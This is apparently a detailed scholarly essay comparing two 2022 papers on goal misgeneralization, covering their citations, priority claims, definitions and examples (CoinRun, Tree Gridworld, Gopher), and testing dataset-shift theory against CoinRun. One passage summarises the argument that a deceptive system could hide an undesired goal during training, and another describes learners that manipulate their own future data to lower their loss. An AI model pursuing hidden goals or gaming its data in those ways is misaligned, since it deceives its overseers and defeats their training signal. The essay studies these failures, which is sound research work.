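The paper no longer cites Dennett or works on label noise (wrong answers in the training data) and gradient starvation, in which a network that has found one easy feature stops learning from others. Dropping gradient starvation is slightly surprising, since it could explain why an agent would learn about the wall and never about the coin. References on adversarial examples, the largest group in May 2021, fell from ten to three and lost their separate paragraph.

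The ICML 2022 paper added few citations to dataset-shift research in the narrower sense. It kept the two works added in June 2021 and cites each for one reason why training and test data might differ. It cites Torralba and Efros for training data that misrepresent the true distribution, and the 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues for distributions that change over time, though the book covers much more than that. The paper still doesn't cite the statistical work on covariate shift, any work on causal confusion, or the 2018 paper that introduced CoinRun. In the talk slides, Langosco and colleagues cite the later Procgen paper for CoinRun.

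The authors don't explain the changes, and crediting them to the ICML reviewers would be guesswork. Possible influences include Krueger's arrival and Robert Kirk, the first author of the survey, whom the authors thank for feedback on drafts.

### How the claim to be first changed

In 2021 the authors had claimed the "first explicit empirical demonstrations" of the failure. The claim survived into 2022, but its wording isn't the same from one text to the next, or even within the official ICML record:

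| Text | What the authors claim to be first with |
|---|---|
| Abstract on the proceedings page | "explicit empirical demonstrations" |
| Abstract in the published paper | "empirical demonstrations" |
| Version 4, related work | "empirical demonstrations", limited to "deep RL systems" |
| Version 4, discussion | "explicit examples", limited to "deep RL systems" |
| Version 7, related work | empirical demonstrations, without that limit |

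There is no sign that Langosco and colleagues meant anything different by these variants, but some are easier to refute than others. An earlier experiment that produced the failure without singling it out would count against the abstract in the paper itself, but not against the one on the proceedings page, which keeps the word "explicit". An earlier case from supervised learning would count against the wording in version 7 but not in version 4. The latest version has one of the broadest claims, although the list of earlier work that might contradict it was still incomplete.

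*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also says that goal misgeneralization had "not been the focus of any previous academic work". The words "focus" and "academic" both narrow this claim. The paper traces public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016, to a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky on "optimization daemons" and a post by Paul Christiano, and describes that discussion as non-academic. *2-D Robustness*, which was about exactly this distinction, was a forum post. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues is harder to exclude, but its main subject was mesa-optimizers. The claim is defensible on those terms, but it is about what researchers had paid attention to, and it would still be true if several of them had seen the failure in passing.

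The authors also say that the literature on OOD generalization as a whole had "largely failed to distinguish" the two kinds of failure. They still call that literature "largely complementary" to their own work. They are more cautious than before about why the distinction matters. In 2021 they warned of arbitrarily bad results, but in the related-work section they now describe the consequences as "potentially more severe".

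The published abstract of "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" adds a claim to "formalize this distinction", and the related-work section presents the formal definition as an advance on the work of Hubinger and colleagues and of Mikulik. This claim is well supported, because the forum discussions of 2019 and 2020 had offered no way to compute which failure had occurred. The method was Orseau's, but applying it to failures of generalization was new.

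### Corrections up to January 2023

The changes between version 4 and version 7 are mostly small. Version 7 adds a reference to Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who built a benchmark of common image corruptions such as noise, blur and altered contrast. It also adds Dan Hendrycks to the acknowledgments. The paper doesn't connect the two changes. The reference is relevant because Langosco and colleagues use altered contrast to illustrate a failure of capability in their ICML slides. When they change the contrast of what the CoinRun agent sees, it stops playing competently.

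Two wording changes affect the meaning. In one place, "demonstrates" became "suggests". In another, version 4 suggested that invariant predictors might help a model learn the true cause of its reward and "increase goal misgeneralization", the opposite of what the authors meant. Version 7 replaces "increase" with "improve".

Version 7 also removes an unfinished appendix on unidentifiability. Its first section consisted of the words "The central cause of", and the rest broke off after a few lines. In those lines, Langosco and colleagues called the unidentifiability of the training reward a "central problem and cause" of the failure and began to argue that every reward function is unidentifiable for sufficiently advanced systems. This adds to the tension, already present in 2021, with their claim that the failure has "distinct causes".

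## DeepMind's 2022 paper and its references

DeepMind's paper extended goal misgeneralization beyond reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues had studied agents in video games and mazes. Shah and colleagues say that any learning system can misgeneralize its goal, and their examples include a language model and image classifiers. This brought their work closer to supervised learning, where researchers had studied dataset shift the longest, but they cite less of that research than the ICML paper does.

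*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* appeared on 4 October 2022, and a second version followed on 2 November. Both have the same title and abstract. The submission grew from 8,610 to 8,624 kilobytes, and its public history lists no reason for the revision. The small increase suggests light editing, but it doesn't show which sentences or references changed.

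In the abstract, Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as "a specific form of robustness failure", which places it inside an existing field. But they contrast it with specification gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in what its designers asked for. This contrast is within AI alignment, and it explains the subtitle.

### Two settings of one network

The formal model compares two parameter settings of the same network, $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$, each a function from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$. For a classifier, $X$ might be photographs and $Y$ labels. For an agent, $X$ is what it has observed so far and $Y$ is its next action, so the same notation covers both. Misgeneralization can occur when both get about the same training score $s$ but differ on the test data:

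$$s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{train}}) \approx s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{train}}), \qquad f_{\theta_1} \neq f_{\theta_2} \text{ on } D_{\text{test}}$$

Shah and colleagues cite no source for this model, which is underspecification in slightly different notation. The model also covers many failures that don't involve a wrong goal. For example, it fits both an agent that gets lost in a new maze and one that goes directly to the wrong corner.

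To pick out the wrong goals, they add a definition. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting:

- the system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal
- its behavior isn't consistent with the intended goal
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal

The DeepMind researchers count a system as capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training a new system from scratch. Tuning might mean improving the prompt or training the system a little more. Readers of *2-D Robustness* got a similar reply in 2019, that one can retrain a model slightly and see whether the missing skill appears.

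The ICML definition, from Langosco and colleagues, requires only that the test reward is low and that the policy's behavior fits the agent explanation better than the device explanation. A policy can therefore meet one definition but not the other. Suppose the CoinRun agent had trained only on dry land, and the test put the coin at the bottom of a lake. If the agent ran expertly to the end of the level, it would be misgeneralizing its goal under the ICML definition. It would not be under DeepMind's definition unless it could quickly learn to dive, because otherwise it couldn't have fetched the coin, whatever its goal was.

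DeepMind's definition is arguably closer to the intuition behind the term, that a system could have done the right thing but did something else. It also applies to systems that have no reward or trajectory. But its third condition is weaker and is open to the 2019 complaint that one can always invent a goal to fit the behavior. The ICML definition limits the candidate goals in advance, while DeepMind's requires someone to judge which alternative goals are sensible. On a generous reading, a clumsy system that is easy to retrain could meet all three conditions.

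The paper's argument about advanced AI also relies on the two-setting model. In the blog post of 7 October 2022, Shah and colleagues compare a system that does what its designers intend with a deceptive one that has an undesired goal and knows it will be penalized for showing it. Both behave well throughout training, so a correct specification doesn't rule out the deceptive one. The argument shows that training could produce either system, but doesn't show how likely each is. Shah and colleagues invite follow-up work on how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice, and they opened a public spreadsheet to collect examples.

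### Four examples, four kinds of shift

In Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were usually around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the monsters eventually disappeared, but the agent kept collecting shields when it should have concentrated on apples.

Tree Gridworld rewards an agent for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The agent learns in one continuous run, without a separate test phase. Chopping as fast as possible does no harm while the agent is unskilled, but as it improves, it clears the whole forest and its reward collapses.

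The arithmetic example uses Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. Shah and colleagues prompted it with ten example dialogues that evaluated expressions with two unknown variables, such as x+y-3, by first asking the user for the variables' values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

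The fourth example came from DeepMind's earlier work on cultural transmission, in which an agent learns by watching another. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

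The change differs in each example: the episodes get longer, the agent thins the forest as its skill improves, the number of unknowns falls to zero, or a companion becomes unreliable. Only the unreliable companion resembles CoinRun, where someone deliberately broke the link between a proxy and the reward. Tree Gridworld, the forest example, is the least like typical dataset shift because the agent itself causes the change during the run.

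The Gopher case shows how the capability condition is supposed to work. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, which were also unlike anything in the prompt, so a general inability to cope with new expressions doesn't explain why it asked for the value of 6. The ten dialogues fit two rules equally well, "ask about every unknown" and "ask at least one question, then answer". These rules give different results only when an expression has no unknowns. Still, it is generous to call the request for the value of 6 the competent pursuit of a goal, and a skeptic could reasonably call it a mistake about what counts as a variable.

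The cultural-transmission case has a different weakness. Shah and colleagues stress that they didn't design the behavior, which makes it better evidence than an environment built to produce the failure. But they did introduce the anti-expert, and the agent came from a project about learning from others. Following the companion was wrong by the standard of the reward, but it was also roughly the skill the project set out to produce.

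### Fifty-seven references

Version 2 has 57 references, nearly as many as the 60 in version 4 of the ICML paper. In the related-work section's single paragraph on robustness, Shah and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for distributional shift, and D'Amour and colleagues for underspecification.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda widely read by people who work on AI safety, has a section on systems that meet unfamiliar inputs. That section discusses covariate shift, so a reader who followed DeepMind's reference to the agenda would reach dataset-shift research in two steps. Langosco and colleagues cite the agenda for a different topic, the difficulty of specifying a reward.

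The differences are larger for work on generalization:

| Earlier work | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification | Cited | Cited |
| Amodei and colleagues' safety agenda | Cited for reward specification | Cited for distributional shift |
| The 2009 volume on dataset shift | Cited for distributions that change over time | Not cited |
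| Invariant risk minimization | Cited as a possible remedy | Not cited |
| Geirhos and colleagues on shortcut learning | Cited for why models are fragile | Not cited |
| Kirk and colleagues' survey of generalization in reinforcement learning | Cited as a review | Not cited |

The DeepMind list also has nothing from the theory of domain adaptation, in which researchers try to predict how badly a model trained on one domain will do on another. Elsewhere, the paper does cite work on out-of-distribution data by Hendrycks and colleagues (2019 and 2020) and Fort and colleagues (2021).

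The missing works were not hard to find, since Shah and colleagues discuss the definition in the ICML paper, which cites four of those works. They may have thought one reference to underspecification was enough for a short paragraph, or that the rest had little to do with goals. Either reason would be defensible in a paper that reported only experiments with agents, but it is harder to defend here because they extend their concept to classifiers, the subject of most of the missing literature.

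The omissions also affect the remedies in Shah and colleagues' blog post, which singles out two approaches from alignment research that they were already working on. One is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals what it is computing. The other is recursive evaluation, in which people use AI systems to help them judge other AI systems. The post doesn't mention dataset-shift research or methods that look for relations that stay stable across environments, although Langosco and colleagues had suggested such methods for goal misgeneralization.

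### Spurious correlations as goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues make their broadest claim in Appendix B.2, which discusses spurious correlations in medical images and photographs of faces. They write that this kind of failure "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization".

Their definition gives a way to check. In an invented example, a network has to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Nearly all the sick patients in its training data came from one hospital, whose machine prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The network learns to look for the mark and fails on images from elsewhere. Its behavior is consistent with "detect the mark" but not with "detect pneumonia", so two of the definition's three conditions hold.

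The remaining condition is capability, which can't be determined from the X-ray images alone, because two networks could give identical answers on every image and still belong in different categories. If the network also learned what diseased lungs look like but gave that evidence little weight, a short round of extra training on images without the mark should fix the problem, and the case would count as goal misgeneralization. If it never learned anything about lungs because the mark was all it needed, the extra training would amount to teaching the task from scratch, and the case would be a capability failure.

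This is progress on the panda problem, the 2019 question of how to tell a bad panda classifier from a good classifier of something else, because it replaces an argument about words with an experiment someone could run. But it means that a spurious correlation isn't automatically a case of goal misgeneralization, and that each example has to be tested separately.

Langosco and colleagues had been more cautious, writing only that goal misgeneralization "can also resemble" problems in supervised learning. They say one reason to study reinforcement learning is that goals and capabilities are difficult to separate in supervised learning. The two papers that established the term, published within about three months of each other, disagree about whether it is useful for an ordinary image classifier.

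The disagreement affects which work demonstrated goal misgeneralization first. If the term covers classifiers that rely on spurious correlations, researchers had been publishing demonstrations for years before 2021 without using the name. One example would be a network that fails to recognize a cow on a beach, provided it could quickly learn to do so. The ICML paper's claim to the first empirical demonstrations would then hold only in the versions that limit it to deep reinforcement learning. If the term covers only agents, the claim is easier to defend, but most of Appendix B.2 does not describe goal misgeneralization.

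Another problem with the wide reading is that the usual argument that a wrong goal is more dangerous than incompetence is about agents. A classifier only outputs a label. A wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, but the X-ray network isn't steering towards that outcome or overcoming obstacles to reach it. The X-ray network and the CoinRun agent may well go wrong for the same reason, but the argument applies only to the agent.

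### Shifts that an agent causes itself

Shah and colleagues also claim to be the first to apply the idea of goal misgeneralization to distribution shifts caused by an agent's own behavior. In their example, Tree Gridworld, the agent's past experience fits both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop at a rate the forest can sustain". As the agent becomes more skilled, it creates a situation in which the two goals require different behavior.

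Two years earlier, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had named and studied shifts of this general kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. If a crash-prediction system is trained in summer and then used in snow, the shift is ordinary. If its warnings help drivers avoid collisions, the system changes its own data, which is a desirable auto-induced shift.

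Krueger and colleagues start from the literature that the DeepMind paper leaves out. They take their definition of dataset shift from Moreno-Torres and colleagues and the 2009 volume, then apply the categories of shift to a news recommender. Inflammatory stories may cause covariate shift by driving away moderate readers, which changes who uses the service. They may also cause concept shift by changing what the remaining readers want to click on.

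Their worry is that a learner might improve its score by changing the data instead of by predicting better. One of their tests isolates this with a very simple problem. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no variance at the next step:

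$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s_t\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad s_{t+1} = 0 \text{ if and only if } \hat{y}_2 > 0.5$$

Honest predictions give a total expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + 1$ per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every time gives about $0 + 1.25$, so this trick lowers the total error whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. It raises the error immediately and lowers it one step later, so a learner that minimizes only its current loss has no reason to use it.

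Learners under ordinary training almost never sacrificed present accuracy for easier data later. Large populations often learned to do so when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In a simulated news service, the same method improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely removed the effect in the simple tests but didn't work for the news service.

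Tree Gridworld is a slightly different case. The learners that worried Krueger and colleagues cause a shift and do better by the measure their designers chose. The problem is what that measure leaves out, which they call a specification problem. The tree-chopping agent also causes a shift, but it then does worse by its own reward, even though that reward is correctly specified. Krueger and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning normally encourages agents to change their data, since agents are supposed to move to better states.

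The DeepMind claim therefore holds if "this lens" means the concept of goal misgeneralization, which was barely a year old under that name. It would be false if it meant that DeepMind had discovered that learners shift their own data. Krueger and colleagues didn't claim that discovery either. They coined the term for it but wrote that they were "far from the first to study it". One of their sources is a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues on pneumonia, in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relaxed their care because of that prediction, the prediction would become false. The ICML paper had also already connected this kind of shift to goal misgeneralization by remarking that an agent that learns online shifts its own training distribution, though it reported no experiment on this.

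Shah and colleagues don't cite the 2020 paper, although Leike began the work while at DeepMind, and Krueger and colleagues thank the company's AI safety team for extensive feedback. The ICML paper, which Krueger co-wrote, cites the 2020 paper, but for the separate problem of systems that pursue the right objective by undesirable means.

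## Whether dataset-shift theory already described the failure

Four theoretical works on changing data are missing from both papers' reference lists:

- Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2001), which other authors usually date to 2000
- *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), on domain adaptation
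- *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012)
- a 2016 paper on invariant causal prediction by Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen

None of the four is in the June 2021 preprint, version 4 of the ICML paper or version 2 of DeepMind's paper.

The papers do cite other publications by some of the researchers whose work they omit. The June preprint and the ICML paper cite the 2009 volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, whose contributors include Shimodaira, Ben-David and Schölkopf. Shah and colleagues cite a textbook that Ben-David co-wrote, but only for the no-free-lunch theorem, as a reason complete robustness may be impossible to guarantee. Whether the omissions matter depends on what the missing works would have added, which is easiest to find out by applying them to CoinRun.

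### CoinRun as covariate shift

Let $x$ be a complete level, including the position of the coin, and let $y$ be the right way to play it. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. In the test, it was in random places, so $p(x)$ changed. The rules and the reward (10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else) stayed the same, so the right way to play any particular level, and therefore $p(y \mid x)$, did too. This kind of change is covariate shift.

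Using whole levels helps here because an agent sees only one frame at a time, and its moves affect which frames come next. Two agents in the same level would therefore see different data.

The classification also depends on what $x$ includes. Suppose $x$ records only whether the agent has reached the end wall, and $y$ is whether it gets the reward. Reaching the wall always brought the reward in training but rarely does in the test, so $p(y \mid x)$ has changed and the experiment is a case of concept shift. This choice of $x$ fits an agent that responds only to the wall. If $x$ describes the whole level, the same experiment is a case of covariate shift.

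Now compare two policies, "go right" and "go to the coin", and assume that both play perfectly. If $J$ is the average reward and $q$ is the share of test levels in which the coin happens to lie in the path of an agent running right, then

$$J_{\text{train}}(\text{right}) = J_{\text{train}}(\text{coin}) = 10, \qquad J_{\text{test}}(\text{right}) = 10q < 10 = J_{\text{test}}(\text{coin})$$

In their replication of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in the test levels. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level scored almost the same as when the coin was visible, which suggests that it earned its reward in those levels by running into coins by accident.

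### Weighting the levels

Shimodaira corrects for covariate shift with the importance weight, $w(x) = p_{\text{test}}(x) / p_{\text{train}}(x)$. If the coin never moved in training, the denominator is zero for every level with a displaced coin, so the weight is undefined.

The weights become defined once some training levels have random coins. Suppose a share $r$ of the training levels comes from the same distribution as the test levels, and the rest have the coin at the end:

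$$p_{\text{train}}(x) = (1 - r)\,p_{\text{fixed}}(x) + r\,p_{\text{test}}(x)$$

For a displaced coin, $p_{\text{fixed}}(x) = 0$, so the weight is $1/r$. Each level with a displaced coin counts 50 times when $r$ is 2%, and about nine times when $r$ is 11%, the largest share in the June 2021 preprint. Levels with the coin at the end get a weight close to zero because they are common in training and rare in the test.

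Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 training levels, so 2% is 2,000 levels. Weighting puts nearly all the emphasis on those 2,000, so the result is about as noisy as if they were the only levels.

But Langosco and colleagues used ordinary training, without these weights, and 2% was still enough to make the agent much more likely to go for the coin. Shimodaira's analysis suggests why. If a model can express the true relation between $x$ and $y$, ordinary fitting should find it without weights, given enough data. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of university slides, credits Shimodaira with the first analysis of this and gives a short proof. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the model and $R^{(k)}(\theta)$ the average loss of parameters $\theta$ on inputs from distribution $k$, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. Then

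$$R^{(k)}(\theta) - R^{(k)}(\theta^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^{(k)}}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right] \geq 0$$

The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. So $\theta^*$ has the lowest possible loss on both the training and the test distribution, even if the inputs appear in very different proportions in the two. For linear regression, Tian shows that the extra error in the new setting shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

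The proof shows that no parameters do better than $\theta^*$, but others could do equally well. The average covers only inputs that occur in distribution $k$, so if other parameters give the same answers as $\theta^*$ on every training level, the difference is zero, whatever they do when the coin is somewhere else. "Go right" ties with "go to the coin" in this way. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels breaks the tie, because "go right" then loses reward.

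Citing Shimodaira would therefore have helped mainly to rule out the explanation that the network was too simple to learn the intended behavior. The network did learn to go for the coin when the training levels were more varied.

An agent can still succeed where the weights are undefined. In DeepMind's replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The weight for a coin farther left was still undefined, but the small variation in position was enough for the agents to learn to pursue coins. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of their maze, however, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The ratio of two input distributions doesn't capture the inductive biases behind such differences.

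### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues ask when a classifier trained in one domain, the source $S$, will work in another, the target $T$. Their running example is a spam filter trained on one group of users' email that has to work for a new user. They allow the correct label for the same input to differ between domains, so their result covers more than covariate shift.

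Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the learning method could produce, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the two domains. Leaving aside the uncertainty from finite samples, they prove that for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

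The middle term measures the distance between the two input distributions, $D_S$ and $D_T$. To calculate it, take two classifiers and find how often they disagree in each domain. The distance is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{x \sim D_S}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim D_T}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \right|$$

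The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves in the two domains. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier does well in both, and training on the source is unlikely to produce a good one for the target.

The theorem is about yes-or-no classification, so CoinRun has to be simplified before it applies. Suppose each example is a level with one place marked on it, and the classifier has to predict whether the agent should go there. Under the "right" rule, the answer is yes if the marked place is at the end of the level. Under the "coin" rule, it is yes if the coin is there. In training, the marked place is the end of the level in half the examples and some other place without a coin in the rest. In the test, the coin is never at the end, and the marked place is the end in half the examples and the coin's location in the rest.

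On the training examples, the two rules always agree and both are correct. On the test examples, they always disagree. The "right" rule gets every answer wrong and the "coin" rule gets every answer right. So this pair gives a distance of $2 \times |0 - 1| = 2$, the largest possible value, and adding more classifiers to $\mathcal{H}$ can't reduce it. The coin rule makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda = 0$. For both rules, the bound is

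$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq 0 + 1 + 0 = 1$$

An upper limit of 1 on the error rate guarantees nothing, because no error rate can be higher than 1. The limit is the same for a rule that is always wrong in the test and one that is always right. It isn't too pessimistic, since the always-wrong rule reaches it, but it provides no way to tell which rule training will produce.

Adding 2% of levels with randomly placed coins barely changes the bound. If the coin is displaced in all of them, the two rules disagree on 2% of the training examples, and half the distance is at least 0.98. The bound on the coin rule's error falls from 1 to no lower than 0.98, although its real error is zero. In the CoinRun experiments, the same change greatly reduced the failure. The bound covers every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that fits the data, including very strange ones, so it misses most of the improvement from training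 on examples where the two rules disagree.

Finite samples make matters worse. With $m'$ unlabelled examples from each domain, the full theorem adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d \log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

$\delta$ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. With 100,000 examples from each domain and $\delta = 0.05$, this term alone exceeds 1 when $d$ is above about 255. The VC dimension of a deep network is normally far higher.

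Ben-David and colleagues' work would still have been useful to the goal misgeneralization researchers. It shows how to estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source examples from unlabelled target ones. In CoinRun, the classifier could learn to detect coins away from the end of the level, and would separate the two sets easily. That would warn the designers that something had changed before anyone measured the agent's reward. But the classifier would also flag a new background color that didn't affect the agent at all, so someone would still have to judge which changes matter.

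Their second question is how to use a small amount of labelled data from the target, which is very close to the situation in the 2% runs. They consider learners that minimize a weighted error, $\varepsilon_\alpha(h) = \alpha\,\varepsilon_T(h) + (1 - \alpha)\,\varepsilon_S(h)$, and prove that

$$|\varepsilon_\alpha(h) - \varepsilon_T(h)| \leq (1 - \alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda\right)$$

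If every level counts equally, the randomized levels get a weight $\alpha$ of 0.02, and the training error can differ from the test error by up to 0.98. Giving them half the total weight reduces the maximum difference to 0.5, but half the training signal then comes from only 2,000 levels. The best $\alpha$ depends on this trade-off. In a sentiment-classification experiment, Ben-David and colleagues got better results from intermediate values than from weighting every example equally or using either domain alone. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of randomized levels but report no runs that gave those levels extra weight, and Ben-David and colleagues' 2010 paper would have been a good reason to try this.

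One remedy that Shah and colleagues at DeepMind suggest relies on the same idea of disagreement between classifiers. The system would keep several functions that fit the training data and ask a human when their answers differ. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" would give different answers once the coin was moved. Shah and colleagues warn that the system may be too cautious if it has to wait for all the functions to agree.

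### Causal direction

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the effect of a shift depends on whether a model predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. They consider the simplest case, with one cause, one effect and no hidden common causes, and assume that the mechanism connecting the two is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs. In one of their examples, a model predicts how cells splice genetic sequences. Different species have different sequences, but they may share the same basic splicing mechanism, so a model that has learned the mechanism should still work on a new species.

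CoinRun fits this pattern fairly well. The level is the cause, the right way to play it is the effect, and the mechanism is the game's rules and reward. Moving the coin changes the level without changing the mechanism. Schölkopf later wrote in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that we should expect robustness to covariate shift when a model predicts effect from cause. By that standard, CoinRun should have been one of the easier problems.

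Schölkopf and colleagues warned in 2012 that even if $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, a learned rule may not suit the new inputs, because "prediction from finite data may favor simple functions" that fit only where the training inputs are common. "Go right" is such a function. This warning comes closer to describing the CoinRun failure than anything else in the four works, and it appeared nine years before the preprint. Schölkopf and colleagues say that Storkey had already described this type of covariate shift in his chapter of the 2009 volume.

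The causal view also implies that more unlabelled inputs shouldn't help a model that predicts effect from cause, because the distribution of inputs carries no information about how the cause produces the effect. Neither goal misgeneralization paper makes this prediction. An agent could study thousands of levels with displaced coins, but if it never found out which actions earned a reward there, it couldn't tell from the levels alone that the reward depended on the coin rather than the wall. The evidence for this prediction is limited. Schölkopf and colleagues proved no theorems and ran no new experiments, but checked the prediction against results from three other studies.

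Image classifiers often work in the opposite direction, inferring a cause from its effect. When someone writes a 7, for example, their intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the classifier has to infer that intention. Unlabelled images may then help, because their distribution carries information about the right labels. This would have given Shah and colleagues a reason to treat their agents and their image classifiers separately. It wouldn't have settled their medical examples, though, because a detail that varies between hospitals can be related to the disease through a hidden common cause, which the 2012 framework excludes.

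### Invariance across environments

Peters, who also co-wrote the 2012 paper, worked with Bühlmann and Meinshausen to develop the causal idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It starts with data from several environments and a list of variables that might cause an outcome. For each subset of the variables, it tests whether the subset's relation to the outcome is the same in all the environments. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

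Suppose the outcome is the reward in CoinRun and the two possible causes are touching the coin and reaching the end wall. In the original training levels, each passes the test on its own. These two subsets share no variable, so the procedure selects nothing. If a second environment has randomly placed coins, the wall alone fails, because reaching it brings the reward much less often there. The coin still passes, both alone and together with the wall. The empty subset also fails if agents earn the reward at different rates in the two environments, and the procedure then selects the coin.

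On the original levels, invariant causal prediction would return no answer because the data can't separate the candidate causes of the reward, whereas reinforcement learning always returns a policy, which will still produce some behavior when the coin is moved. The comparison would have shown Langosco and colleagues that a learning procedure can detect the ambiguity in the reward and leave it unresolved.

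Both versions of their paper instead cite invariant risk minimization, a later method that brings a similar idea to neural networks. It splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a predictor $w$, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average loss in training environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

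The constraint requires a single $w$ to be the best predictor in every environment. A feature whose relation to the outcome varies between environments can't meet it, because each environment would need a different $w$.

With only one environment, the sum has one term, and the constraint requires $w$ to be the best predictor for that environment. Any solution that ordinary training would choose already satisfies this, so the constraint rules out neither "go right" nor "go to the coin", and the two still score equally well.

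Treating each of CoinRun's 100,000 training levels, or each group of levels, as a separate environment doesn't help either. The coin is at the end of every level, so a predictor that uses the wall satisfies every constraint.

If the coin is placed randomly in one group of levels and the designers label that group as a separate environment, invariant risk minimization's constraint does rule out the wall as the goal. But those levels also lead ordinary training to favor the coin, as the 2% runs show. Invariant risk minimization might still work better when displaced coins are so rare that they barely affect ordinary training.

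### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose one agent falls into a pit at the first jump, and another avoids every obstacle but runs past the coin to the wall. Both get zero reward, so they have the same error rate, and none of the four theoretical works distinguishes between them. The case for calling goal misgeneralization new depends on how much the difference between them matters.

Whether dataset-shift theory distinguishes competent failure from incompetent failure depends partly on how one measures error. A yes-or-no answer can only be right or wrong, but a reward can fall well below zero. In DeepMind's example of an agent that follows a companion between colored spheres, standing still or moving at random usually earned 0 or 1, while following the misleading companion earned a large negative reward. Measuring the shift by lost reward would show that the competent failure was worse.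 Ben-David and colleagues note that other measures of loss lead to other forms of their bound, so dataset-shift theory can take severity into account.

It is harder to express what the agent is aiming at, though their notation partly captures it. They define $\varepsilon_T(h, f)$ as the rate at which $h$ disagrees with any function $f$ in the target domain, even if $f$ gives wrong answers. The CoinRun agent disagrees often with "go to the coin" and rarely with "go right", which looks like a definition of goal misgeneralization in the language of domain adaptation.

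However, the definition is open to the 2019 objection that one can always invent a goal to fit the behavior. If any function $f$ can count as a goal, the agent that falls into the pit pursues the goal "fall into the pit" without error. The definition therefore needs some restriction on which functions count as goals, and the four works don't provide one. The ICML paper adds this restriction to the theory by fixing the candidate rewards in advance.

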